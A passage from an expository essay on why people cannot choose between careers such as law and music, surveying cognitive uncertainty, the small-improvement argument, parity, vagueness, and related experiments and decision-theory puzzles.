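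Enke and Graeber ask, for example, how much guaranteed money would be exactly as good to you as a 30 per cent chance of winning $150. The gamble pays $45 on average, but the right answer depends on your attitude to risk, and few people have a figure ready. They ran experiments on choices between risky options, how people form beliefs, and forecasts of economic variables. In each area, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to differences in probability, so their answers clustered around an intermediate value.

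Suppose someone who doesn't care about risk treats every probability as if it were halfway between its true value and 50 per cent. She treats a 30 per cent chance of $150 as a 40 per cent chance, so she values it at $60 instead of $45 and appears to seek risk. She treats a 90 per cent chance of the same amount as a 70 per cent chance, so she values it at $105 instead of $135 and appears to avoid risk. Economists have long known that people tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely. An earlier version of the paper, by Enke and Graeber (2019), lists this pattern among those that cognitive uncertainty helps to explain.

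People who are unsure of themselves might differ from others in many ways, so a correlation alone wouldn't show that uncertainty causes the pattern. Enke and Graeber therefore also manipulated uncertainty, for example by making a problem more complex, and separately changed the default answer towards which uncertain people drift. They interpret the results as causal evidence.

Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) describe the underlying model as combining a person's initial belief about the best response with the noise that deliberation adds. We can add an initial belief to the model of repeated estimates. Suppose that before Ana thinks about the careers, she expects the difference between them to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If she estimates after one round of thought that law is better by 0.8, she should give that estimate half the weight and conclude that law is better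 by 0.4. After 25 rounds, she should give the average of her estimates 96 per cent of the weight.

Enke and Graeber's abstract gambles are simpler than a choice of career, but their findings suggest a problem with asking people for percentages. If everyone's stated chance of choosing a job moved halfway towards 50 per cent, Ana would report about 63 per cent for law instead of 75, and a researcher would predict that 63 of 100 students like her would choose law, when 75 would. The estimate of how much extra salary would bring her to 50 per cent would hardly change, falling from about €13,000 to €12,600, because her stated chances would also respond less to salary. This kind of error would therefore distort predictions of how many people will choose each career more than estimates of the trade-offs they would accept.

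In a column, Enke and Graeber give an example of "50:50" meaning "I don't know". In April 2011, intelligence officers told Barack Obama there was a 30 to 95 per cent probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Obama replied that it was 50:50.

Delays produce a similar effect. Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* reports experiments in which people who were less sure of their decisions treated different delays as partly alike, which can make them look very impatient. Suppose Ana would accept 4 per cent less money to avoid each year of waiting, but treats every delay as halfway between its true length and five years. She would treat a one-year wait for €100 as a three-year wait and accept about €88 today. Her answer would reflect confusion about the question, but a researcher might conclude that she was too impatient for a long legal training.

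Measures of cognitive uncertainty can't detect mistakes that people don't notice. If Ana got her sum wrong, she might be completely sure of the wrong career. Alternatively, she might report a lot of uncertainty because she had finished thinking and found no ranking. So we can't tell from how sure she says she is whether more thought would help.

### Whether more thought would always close the gap

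Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed this question below *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. One commenter described a career as an accountant, the same career with an extra dollar of salary, and a career as a musician. The commenter thought a person could reasonably lack a preference between the ordinary accounting career and a gamble that would almost certainly make her a musician but had a small chance of making her the better-paid accountant.

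Another commenter found this unconvincing, because anyone who works out values with finite precision will be unable to rank some options that are very close together. Suppose law is worth 45.2 to Ana and music 44.8, but she can work out each value only to within a point. With ten times the precision, she would see that law was better. The extra effort might outweigh the 0.4 gain, so it could be sensible to leave the two unranked. But a version of Ana who could make the finer comparison with no extra effort would do better by Ana's own standards.

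The first commenter accepted that some people have gaps in their preferences only because they haven't bothered to work out the correct ranking. Others might have gaps with no correct way to fill them in. The two then disagreed about whether this second group would lose anything by leaving the gaps unfilled.

Wentworth and Lorell argue in the post that they would. We can adapt their argument to the accounting example. A coin toss will give Ana either the ordinary accounting job or a job as a musician. If she gets accounting, someone will offer her music in exchange. If she gets music, someone will offer her the accounting job with the extra dollar. She can't rank music against either accounting job, so she would normally refuse either swap and have an even chance of ordinary accounting or music. If she commits before the toss to accepting whichever swap is offered, she has an even chance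 of music or better-paid accounting. Her chance of music is the same, and the other job she might get is one she prefers to ordinary accounting.

If the offers aren't equally common, she can choose at random which to accept. Suppose the offer to swap music for better-paid accounting comes only half the time. If she then accepts the offer of music only half the time, she keeps a 50 per cent chance of music and has a 25 per cent chance of each accounting job.

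This works only if Ana judges her plans by the overall chance of each job. Whichever job the coin gives her, accounting or music, the plan moves her to the other, and she doesn't regard either swap as an improvement when it happens. She must also know how often each offer will come. Wentworth and Lorell say that their argument isn't fully rigorous, and that it may fail when the parties disagree about future offers (their example is two friends with different tastes choosing a pizza).

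Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Ana can gain by adopting some ranking. In the example, she acts as if music were better than ordinary accounting and worse than accounting with an extra dollar. She adopts this ranking because it suits the offers she expects, and another might be more profitable if the offers were different. The argument doesn't imply that thinking more carefully about accounting and music would have led her to this ranking.

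To show that Ana's gap comes from finite precision, the second commenter would need evidence that her estimates settle on one career as she thinks more, and on the same career whichever considerations she starts with. The first commenter would have to show that Ana could finish all the relevant reasoning and still have at least two complete rankings that fitted her beliefs and tastes equally well. Mandler's rule of keeping what she has unless offered something better would lead her to refuse both swaps and so miss the gain from the coin toss. To show that her gap is harmless, the first commenter would also have to explain why she needn't regret missing that gain.

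Giving Ana more time may not settle the matter. If law were better by only 0.01 units instead of 0.3, she would need 22,500 rounds of thought to name it 93 per cent of the time. An interviewer would learn more by adding a raise worth one unit to the legal career. If the two careers had been that close, 25 rounds would then be enough for Ana to choose law almost every time. If she still couldn't choose, errors of this size wouldn't explain her hesitation. Philosophers use cases like this in the small-improvement argument for a gap that more thought would not close.

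## Cases where there may be no preference to find

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), later examples often take the same form.

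Ruth Chang's version, quoted in Raleigh (2023), *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. Chang asks readers to fill in the details of both careers until it is as plausible as possible that neither is better. She then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary, and thinks it doesn't follow that the legal career is now better.

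If Ana's hesitation is like this, her preferences are incomplete, and she could think for another year without finding a preference between the two careers.

### The small-improvement argument

A sweetening is a small improvement that we add to one option to test whether it settles the choice. The small-improvement argument uses a sweetening to show that someone isn't indifferent. Applied to Ana, it has four premises:

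1. She doesn't prefer law to music, or music to law.
2. She prefers law with an extra €1,000 a year to law without it.
3. She doesn't prefer law with the extra €1,000 to music.
4. If she were indifferent between law and music, she would prefer to music anything that she prefers to law.

If she were indifferent, then by premises 2 and 4 she would prefer the better-paid legal career to music, which contradicts premise 3. So she isn't indifferent, and by premise 1 she doesn't prefer either career. Her preferences therefore violate the completeness axiom.

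Leonard Savage hinted at this idea in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa's 1974 example, which Raleigh also quotes, describes a woman who can't choose between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she can't choose between her virtue and $1,500 either.

Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the contemporary debate to a test that Raz based on such cases. When neither of two options is better, the test is whether there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. If so, the first two aren't equally good.

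Raz and Chang ask which career is better, and Chang insists that we say in what respect. Otherwise we might sweeten an option in a way that doesn't bear on the comparison. For example, a free beach holiday could make a job more tempting without making it a better career. This is less of a problem when we ask which career Ana prefers, because her preference takes account of everything she cares about, including holidays.

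### Why "lawyer or musician?" is not enough

Ana's uncertainty about how each career would turn out can't explain why sweetening one career doesn't make her prefer it. In the first example, law was worth 45 to her, and music would also be worth 45 if she had a 31.25 per cent chance of an orchestra seat. Suppose this is her estimate and she has done the sum. She doesn't know whether she would end up in an orchestra or teaching reluctant children, but she is exactly indifferent between the careers. A raise worth one unit would bring law to 46, and she should then choose it.

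Now suppose she doesn't know which career has the higher expected utility. Her best guess is that they are equal, with a standard error of 10 units. The same raise increases the chance that law is better from 50 to only 54 per cent. If she had to bet, she should bet on law, but if we ask which she prefers, she can honestly say she still doesn't know.

| Ana's state | Before the raise | After the raise |
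|---|---|---|
| She knows that the expected utilities are equal | Indifferent | Prefers law |
| She doesn't know which is higher | Can't say | Still can't say |
| She has no ranking | Can't say | Still can't say |

So the small-improvement argument works only if we can exclude the middle row. To do that, we need options described more fully than "lawyer" and "musician", and a person who knows what she thinks of them.

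Short descriptions also make it hard to apply the sweetening. If we offer Ana €1,000 more for being a lawyer, she may wonder what the salary was before. If she pictured a small practice when we first asked and a large firm when we mentioned money, we haven't improved the career she was considering. She may also infer longer hours from the higher salary, as in the fill-in problem, which could make premise 2 false.

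### Whether people just don't know what they prefer

The philosopher Donald Regan thinks the middle row describes every such case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that if two things are "sufficiently well specified", either one is better than the other or they are precisely equal in value. According to Raleigh, Regan also argues that a fully rational person would never be justified in accepting the first three premises together, and should judge only that she is uncertain how the options compare.

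On this view, Ana's mistake is in premise 1. She is justified in saying that she can't tell which career she prefers, but not in concluding that she prefers neither. If she can't tell, we can't infer from her continued hesitation whether she is indifferent.

Chang's instruction to fill in the details of each career is a partial answer. If Ana knows the salary, hours, town and colleagues, she can't be hesitating because she lacks those facts. But she may still not know how much she would enjoy the work, and a longer description gives her more to weigh. She could easily find it harder to work out her preference between two fully described careers than between two careers described in one word each.

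Chang's other reply is to use simpler cases. *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield, 2014) describes one in which a cup of tea tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of coffee, and adding a little sugar to the tea doesn't make it taste better than the coffee. But adding a penny to one of two equal sums of money would make it the better option.

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) develops this reply with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. You taste both and judge that neither tastes better to you right now. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't think it tastes better than the sorbet. You aren't missing information, because both desserts are in front of you. Chang argues that you have first-personal authority here, meaning your own judgement settles which tastes better to you, within a margin of error. If the cream makes too small a difference, she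 suggests adding a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon.

But Ana's margin of error can depend on what she is comparing. Suppose she can compare two slices of pie to within half a point, but pie with sorbet only to within five points, because she has to weigh warmth and sweetness against sharpness and cold. If the cream adds two points, she will notice that the pie has improved but still be unable to tell whether it is better than the sorbet. Chang's test for having added enough cream is that the pie has definitely improved, which shows only that the cream exceeds the smaller margin. If we kept adding treats until they far exceeded the larger margin, Ana would probably choose the pie whether she had a hidden ranking or a real gap in her preferences.

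Regan's view also has a problem. If Ana can't detect that one dessert tastes better to her right now, even while eating them, it is hard to see what would make it true. A defender could say that, over enough tastings, she would judge one dessert better on average. But she may not accept that average as a description of what she prefers today.

Chang thinks we have the same authority over some serious choices, such as one between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. This seems less convincing, because you would have to predict what a year of headaches would be like. Where we lack that authority, she argues that we need only practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on given the stakes. If you are fairly sure you switched off the kitchen lights, you needn't go back to check, but you would need to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in a hot car. She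 thinks we can sometimes be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good.

The stakes in choosing a career are closer to those in the baby example than in the lights example, and Chang accepts that practical certainty is harder to achieve when more is at stake. She also accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but denies that this ignorance makes the choices hard. The dessert example makes it plausible that people can have gaps in their preferences. It is much weaker evidence that Ana has such a gap between law and music, because her ignorance alone would make her hesitate.

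### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Suppose that Ana has no hidden ranking. Philosophers disagree about how the two careers then compare.

Raz thinks the two careers are incomparable. According to Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, Raz believes that Ana can use reason to identify which options are worth considering, but not to choose between incomparable ones. She has to make that choice by an act of will. Her choice is arbitrary, but Raz still counts it as justified because both options were reasonable.

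*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) proposes a fourth relation besides "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Two options are on a par if they are comparable but none of the usual three relations holds between them. Derek Parfit called a similar idea rough equality. In his example, a novelist and a poet are competing for a prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but this doesn't make him better than the novelist.

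To show that such options are comparable, Chang uses what she calls the chaining argument. Boot illustrates it with careers that get points for salary and for working environment:

| Career | Salary | Working environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Career C is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. Suppose we raise C's salary one point at a time until it matches A's. Chang assumes that such a small change in a single respect can't make two comparable careers incomparable. If she is right, each career in this series is comparable with B, including A. Since A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good, the two must then be on a par.

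Boot objects that the comparison changes partway through the chain. As long as C's salary is no higher than 5, B is at least as good in both respects, so we can rank it first without asking how much salary matters. When C's salary reaches 6, we have to weigh salary against working environment, and Raz and Chang disagree about whether we can do this. We could start the chain with a career that scores 6 and 5, but then we would have to assume that we can compare it with B.

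Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". The puzzle of the heap shows how an argument can do this. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if we applied this principle repeatedly, we would have to call a single grain a heap.

Whether the careers are incomparable or on a par matters less for Ana's survey answer. Boot argues that her reasons wouldn't settle the choice in either case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang thinks that if the careers are on a par, Ana could create a new reason to prefer one of them, such as law, by committing herself to it. But a person who gives an interviewer a quick answer probably hasn't committed herself to anything.

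The value of the careers is also distinct from Ana's preference between them. On an account that the Encyclopedia attributes to Joshua Gert and Wlodek Rabinowicz, two careers are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one. Law and music could then be on a par even though Ana has always definitely preferred law. To show that her preferences are incomplete, we need to know her attitudes as well as the merits of the careers.

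John Broome thinks such cases are due to vagueness. He compares one musical career with a row of legal careers ordered from worst to best. The worst legal careers are worse than music and the best are better. Between them is a zone where we can't say that either law or music is better. If the zone contains only one legal career, that career is exactly as good as music. If it contains several, it could be false that law is better and also false that music is better, as Raz and Chang's view requires. Or it could be vague whether law is better, so that the claim is neither true nor false, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

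Broome's case for the second possibility depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. On this principle, if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better. Suppose that in the middle of the zone it is false that either career is better. As we move up the row, we would expect to reach legal careers that are clearly not worse than music and are borderline cases of being better. But the principle implies that these careers *are* better, so there can't be borderline cases at the top of the zone. One extra euro of salary would then have to take a legal career from definitely not better than music to definitely better, which is hard to believe.

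The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers have published many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. But Chang acknowledges in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that most people writing on hard cases explain them by indeterminacy, especially vagueness.

Chang has two main objections to treating hard cases as vague. The first is that if it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the question by deciding to count him as bald, but if Ana decides to count law as better than music, she still has to find out how the careers really compare. The second concerns a series of choices. Ana might give up a place in law for one in music, and later give up music for a slightly worse place in law. Chang thinks that hard cases rationally permit this, because people should be able to change direction in life even at some loss, but that vagueness would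 rule it out.

The first objection may show only that vagueness in important words bothers us more than vagueness in "bald". Broome argues that a vague zone can be wide and matter a great deal. The second objection depends on a controversial view of what it is rational to do. Someone who follows Mandler's rule of keeping what she has wouldn't make the first swap.

If Broome is right, it may be vague whether Ana prefers law, so we might not be able to say that her preferences are incomplete. But an interviewer would still have no hidden preference to discover.

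### Rejecting transitivity instead

Raleigh points out that we can reverse the small-improvement argument. Suppose we keep the first three premises and assume Ana's preferences are complete. Since she prefers neither law nor music, she must be indifferent between them. For the same reason, she must be indifferent between music and the better-paid legal career. Yet she prefers the better-paid legal career to the ordinary one, so premise 4 is false and her preferences aren't transitive.

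The first three premises can't all be true if completeness and transitivity both hold. Regan rejects the combination of the first three premises, Raz and Chang reject completeness, and someone else could reject transitivity. Raleigh concludes that the argument is a red herring, because we need separate reasons for trusting transitivity more than completeness. Chang's version replaces the fourth premise with the claim that we can always substitute one equally good thing for another in a comparison. Raleigh shows that this implies the kind of transitivity the argument needs.

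The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money through a series of trades, each of which they find attractive. Critics reply that a person who foresees this can refuse to trade. There are also apparent counterexamples. In a long row of cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, someone may not mind which of two neighbouring cups she gets, but strongly prefer the first cup to the last.

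The coffee drinker isn't indifferent in the strict sense. If Ana is strictly indifferent between law and music, she must prefer an improved version of either one to the other, so premise 4 is true by definition. We can reject it only by using "indifferent" more loosely, to describe anyone who has no preference either way. Completeness would then hold mostly because we had changed what the word means. The looser sense also wouldn't save the standard theory of utility, because the better-paid legal career would need a higher utility than the ordinary one, while both would need the same utility as music.

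### Lawyers and artists in an experiment

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether ordinary people accept the first three premises. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist, and could answer that law was better, worse or neither. They then compared law plus two extra holidays with art, and finally law with and without the two holidays. Another 97 people answered similar questions comparing work as a lawyer at two successful firms in New York.

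In a second study, 105 people chose between going out with friends and doing sports once a week, with one dollar as the sweetening. Another 104 people chose between two fitness clubs.

| Choice | People asked | "Neither" at first | Still "neither" after the sweetening | Also preferred the sweetened option to its original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | 99 | 42 | 33 | 20 |
| Two law firms | 97 | 92 | 9 | 1 |
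| Friends or sports | 105 | 41 | About 24 | About 17 |

When the options were similar, people who favoured neither usually chose the one that was sweetened. Of the 92 people who favoured neither law firm, 78 chose the one that offered extra holidays. In the fitness club version, 77 per cent of those who had favoured neither club switched to the one that came with a dollar. But of the 42 people who favoured neither law nor art, only 9 chose law when it came with more holidays.

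Messerli and Reuter conclude that hard cases are real, that most people violate transitivity in them, and that the results seem to refute Regan. But "most" refers only to people who had already answered "neither" twice. Among everyone who compared law with art, 20 out of 99 gave all three answers that the argument requires, and more than half expressed a preference straight away. Of the 33 who answered "neither" twice, 13 didn't think the extra holidays made a legal career better, so the holidays weren't a sweetening for them. Messerli and Reuter suggest that some of them may have noticed the inconsistency, stopped paying attention or found the holidays too trivial to matter.

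The results are also compatible with participants not knowing which career was better. The descriptions were almost as short as "lawyer or musician?", although they specified that both careers would be successful. Participants had no way to answer "I don't know", so those who couldn't tell may have answered "neither better nor worse".

In one of the two versions of this objection that Messerli and Reuter discuss, people are unsure of the facts. If so, the pattern should be less common in the second study, because most people know what it is like to see friends or play sports. About 60 per cent stayed with "neither" in the second study, compared with 79 per cent in the first, though Messerli and Reuter regard the results as similar. Factual uncertainty could explain the difference, but so could the change from holidays to a dollar.

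The other possibility is that the options were so close that people were unsure which they preferred. Messerli and Reuter find it implausible that most of them would still be unsure after the sweetening. But Ana's raise increased her chance of being right about law only from 50 to 54 per cent. If people are very unsure to begin with, two extra holidays should leave most of them unsure.

### Ranking with several utility functions

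A single utility function can't represent incomplete preferences, because it gives every option one number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The usual solution is to use a set of utility functions and require them to agree. In the version Schoenfield sets out for parity, one option is better than another if every function in the set gives it a higher number, and the two are equal if every function gives them the same number. If the functions disagree, the options are on a par.

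Here is an example for Ana with two functions, one of which gives more weight to security and the other to performing:

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 60 | 40 |
| Law with an extra €1,000 | 61 | 41 |
| Music | 50 | 50 |
| Law with seventy-hour weeks | 35 | 15 |

The first function ranks law above music and the second does the reverse, so Ana has no preference between them. Both functions rank the better-paid legal career above the ordinary one, so she prefers the better-paid one, but only one of them ranks it above music. All the premises of the small-improvement argument are true of her, including transitivity. She can also make some comparisons between law and music, because both functions rank music above law with seventy-hour weeks.

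This is different from being unsure which function is hers. If Ana thought each function had an even chance of describing her real tastes, she could average them. Law and music would each be worth 50 and the better-paid legal career 51, so the raise would settle her choice. With incomplete preferences, neither function is more truly hers, and she has no probabilities to average with. Gilboa and colleagues also require agreement for their defensible ranking, but across a set of probabilities instead of a set of functions.

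Someone who favours incomparability or vagueness can use the same table. On Broome's view, each function could be one way of making "better" precise. Schoenfield accepts sets of functions as a way to compare outcomes, but argues that the requirement to follow the functions whenever they all agree is mistaken for some gambles between outcomes that are on a par.

In the example, if each €1,000 of a raise adds one point to law on both functions, Ana will prefer law once the raise exceeds €10,000, because law will then score higher on the second function too. This helps us interpret a third study by Messerli and Reuter, in which 155 people compared successful careers as a lawyer and as an architect. The researchers randomly assigned one of the careers to each of 71 people who favoured neither, and asked how many extra days of holiday it would take for them to choose it. The average was 11.4 days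 for law and 7.0 for architecture.

Messerli and Reuter tested whether people regard such careers as strictly incomparable. They argue that if so, anyone who chooses law must be choosing it for the holidays, so people who care more about holidays should need fewer of them to choose law. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how much people cared about holidays and how many they needed, and took this as evidence that the careers are roughly comparable or on a par.

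But we would expect the same relation if the careers were on a par. Suppose one of Ana's functions puts law 10 points behind. If an extra day of holiday is worth one point to her, she needs more than 10 extra days of holiday to choose law, and if it is worth two points, she needs more than 5. So the study can't easily distinguish the two views. It also had only 71 people, so its correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true value from about −0.30 to +0.17.

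The averages from this study suggest a more useful measurement. We find the smallest sweetening that would make Ana choose law, start again and find the smallest that would make her choose music, then add the two. If she had a complete ranking and knew it, they would add up to zero. For example, if she preferred music by 4 points, we would have to add 4 points to law, but could take 4 points away from music before she stopped choosing it. In the table, each career needs 10 extra points, so her gap is 20 points wide. People in the study wanted extra holidays whichever career they were asked about, and the two averages add up to about 18 days.

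Ignorance could also produce a gap like this, if Ana refuses to name a preference until she is confident of it. We could test for this by measuring the gap again after she has spent a month in a law firm and a month with an orchestra. If she was only unsure, the gap should be narrower.

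## How the sources of uncertainty combine in one answer

Ana probably has several reasons to hesitate. She doesn't know how much work there will be for musicians, she isn't sure what she wants from a job, and the interviewer gives her only a few seconds to think. All three affect her one-word answer.

Suppose the market for musicians will be either good or bad, and Ana will turn out to care mostly about autonomy or mostly about money. She thinks all four combinations are equally likely. This table shows how much better law would be for her than music in each case, assuming she can measure both tastes on a common scale:

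| | Taste for autonomy | Taste for money |
|---|---|---|
| Good market for musicians | −8 | +2 |
| Bad market for musicians | +1 | +9 |

The average is (−8 + 2 + 1 + 9) / 4 = +1, so if Ana has to commit today, she should choose law. But she has to estimate this average in her head. If her estimate has a standard error of 2, it will be above zero, and she will say "lawyer", about 69 per cent of the time.

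Ben is sure that he wants autonomy and that the market will be bad, so only one cell of the table applies to him, and it is also +1. If his estimate has the same standard error, he too will say "lawyer" 69 per cent of the time. If we interviewed 1,000 people like Ana and 1,000 like Ben, we would expect about 690 in each group to say "lawyer".

If we ask Ana and Ben how likely they are to choose law once they know everything, Ana should say 75 per cent, because law is better for her in three of the four cases, and Ben should say 100 per cent.

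Ana's percentage also depends on how much she expects to find out before she decides. Leaving aside her errors of calculation:

| What Ana will learn first | When she will choose law | Chance of law | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 100% | 0 |
| The market | If it is bad | 50% | 1.5 |
| Her taste | If she wants money | 50% | 1.75 |
| Both | Unless the market is good and she wants autonomy | 75% | 2 |

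A student who says 50 per cent and one who says 75 may have the same beliefs and tastes and differ only in what they expect to learn. If Ana expects to learn nothing, she should say 100 per cent, the same as Ben.

Unfinished thinking can also hide the difference between Ana and Ben. Suppose both reach the right figures, but know that all their figures could be too high or too low by the same amount, with a standard error of 2. Ben should then say there is a 69 per cent chance that law is really better for him. Ana should say 63 per cent, the average of her chances in the four cases (about 0, 84, 69 and 100 per cent), so the gap between their answers shrinks from 25 percentage points to 6.

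### Why choices don't separate beliefs from tastes

Suppose a researcher knows all four figures in the first table and the size of Ana's errors. From the 69 per cent, he can work out that her average is +1. If p is her chance of a bad market and t is her chance of a taste for money, and she treats the two as independent, then

−8 + 9p + 10t − 2pt = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns. Ana fits it with both chances at 50 per cent, and Ben fits it with p at 100 per cent and t at zero. So does someone who is certain that the market will be good and 90 per cent sure that she wants money. If the researcher wrongly assumes that Ana expects a bad market, he will conclude that she has no interest in money. In practice, he wouldn't know the four figures or the size of her errors either. An average of 2 with a standard error of 4 would also produce "lawyer" 69 per cent of the time.

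We could try to measure Ana's beliefs separately by asking her to bet. If she doesn't mind whether we pay her €100 in a good market or €100 in a bad one, we can conclude that she thinks the two are equally likely only if a euro is worth the same to her in both. If she expects to be short of money in a bad market, so that each euro would be worth twice as much to her then, her indifference means that she gives a bad market a one in three chance, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. More bets on the market wouldn't help, because someone who thinks a bad market half as likely as a good one, but values money twice as much in it, will rank every such bet in the same way as someone who thinks the two equally likely and values money the same in both.

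Betting reveals beliefs only if the prize is worth the same whatever happens. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, uses Frank Ramsey's term "ethically neutral" for events like a coin toss, which Ana cares about only because of what she might win. But she cares about the market for musicians even if she has no bet on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most contemporary authors define a consequence to include every fact about a person's situation that matters to her. On that definition, €100 in a good market and €100 in a bad market are different prizes, so we can't offer Ana the same prize in both.

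We can learn more by asking for beliefs and conditional percentages directly. Ana would put the chance of a bad market at 50 per cent and Ben at 100. If we told them to suppose the market was good, Ana would give law a 50 per cent chance, because she doesn't know her taste, and Ben would give it none. Forced choices wouldn't show this difference even if we stated the market, since both should choose music in a good market and law in a bad one. But we have to trust what they tell us about their beliefs.

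We treat beliefs and tastes differently. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, argue that people commonly accept a voluntary trade based on different tastes as desirable because tastes can't be wrong, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that someone is mistaken. They would count a trade as an improvement only if some shared belief could explain why each person wants it.

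Suppose Ben has a place at a conservatoire and swaps it for Carla's place at law school. Both want autonomy, but they disagree about the market, which Carla thinks has an even chance of being good. Each therefore expects to gain. But whatever the true chance of a good market, law is either better for both or worse for both, so no shared belief could justify the swap. If Ben wanted money instead, law would be better for him in either market, and the swap could then benefit both whenever the chance of a good market was above one in nine.

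If Ana says "lawyer" because she expects a bad market, a friend can check that expectation against employment figures, but if she says it because she wants money, there is nothing to correct. Her case is a mixture, because the 50 per cent chance she assigns to wanting money is a belief about her own tastes, and it could be wrong.

### Five tests and what they predict

Suppose five people can't choose between law and music, each for a single reason. Those unsure of the facts or their tastes have worked out what each career is worth on average and found a tie.

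| Why she can't choose | Add facts | Give experience | Give time to think | Sweeten one option | Allow postponement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lacks facts about the careers | Settles it | Settles it | No change | Settles it | Would pay to wait |
| She doesn't know her tastes | No change | Settles it | No change | Settles it | Would pay to wait |
| She hasn't finished thinking | No change | No change | Settles it | No change | Would pay to wait |
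| She is exactly indifferent | No change | No change | No change | Settles it | Wouldn't pay |
| Her preferences are incomplete | No change | No change | No change | No change | Wouldn't pay |

If two entries in a column are the same, that test can't separate the two reasons. No single test separates all five reasons, but no two rows are identical, so the five tests together could. Indifference and incomplete preferences differ only in the response to sweetening. A small sweetening doesn't settle the choice under either unfinished thinking or incomplete preferences, so to tell those two apart we also need to see whether time to think makes a difference.

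Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes the pattern in the bottom row. One of his examples is a choice between a career that pays more and lets you live near your family and one that offers meaningful work you love. He thinks some people would still have no preference after more thought, or if the meaningful career paid more. He offers this as a judgement about such choices, not a measurement.

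In practice, the tests don't fully separate the sources of uncertainty. A month with an orchestra would give Ana facts and time to think as well as experience, and it might also change her tastes. A raise might make her expect longer hours, and time to think might lead her to construct a preference she didn't have before.

Most people also have more than one reason to hesitate, so a test may move their answers only part of the way. Here is what we would expect from Ana and Ben:

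| What we do | Ana says "lawyer" | Ben says "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the original question | 69% | 69% |
| Tell them the market is bad | 99% | 69% |
| Let them discover that they want autonomy | 4% | 69% |
| Give them 25 times as long to think | 99% | 99% |
| Add one unit to the value of law | 84% | 84% |

Extra time and sweetening affect Ana and Ben equally, because their effects depend only on the average and the error, which are the same for both people. We can tell Ana and Ben apart only by giving them information that one of them already has or by letting them postpone the choice. Waiting until everything was clear, including their own calculations, would be worth about 2.3 units to Ana and 0.3 to Ben.

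### Hare's opaque sweetening case

So far we have given law's advantage as a number in every case. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no universal scale of value, and that this fundamentally limits most existing models of decision-making in economics and psychology. If Ana's preferences between the final outcomes are incomplete, some cells of her table have no number and we can't calculate an average.

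In Doody's example, someone is choosing between law school and a doctorate in philosophy, and she can't rank being a successful lawyer against being a professor. She also faces risk, because law school might end in failure and debt, and the doctorate might not lead to a permanent job.

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, starts from a lack of preference that survives small improvements to either option. The problem that he built on it is known as opaque sweetening. In Doody's version, someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. Ana has no preference between the holidays, and an extra $20 with either one wouldn't change that. We now add $20 to the larger box, and she must choose a box:

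| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with $20 | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Larger box without the $20 | Skiing | Beach |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

The middle row isn't on offer, but Doody uses it to show that four plausible principles conflict:

- Neutrality: if two options give the same chances of the same outcomes, Ana should be indifferent between them.
- Strict Dominance: if she prefers the outcome of one option however the coin lands, she should prefer that option.
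- Sensitivity to Sweetening: if she prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she should prefer X to Z.
- Never Worse: if she wouldn't prefer the outcome of X to that of Y however the coin lands, rationality doesn't require her to prefer X to Y.

The proof has four steps:

1. Without the $20, each box gives an even chance of each holiday. By Neutrality, Ana should be indifferent between them.
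2. Adding $20 to the larger box improves it whether the coin landed heads or tails. By Strict Dominance, she should prefer the larger box with the $20 to the larger box without it.
3. By Sensitivity to Sweetening, she should therefore prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box.
4. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between skiing with $20 and the beach. If it landed tails, it is between the beach with $20 and skiing. She has no preference in either case, so by Never Worse she isn't required to prefer the larger box. This contradicts step 3.

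Anyone who thinks incomplete preferences can be rational must reject at least one of the four. Most of the debate is about Neutrality and Never Worse.

### The case for each side

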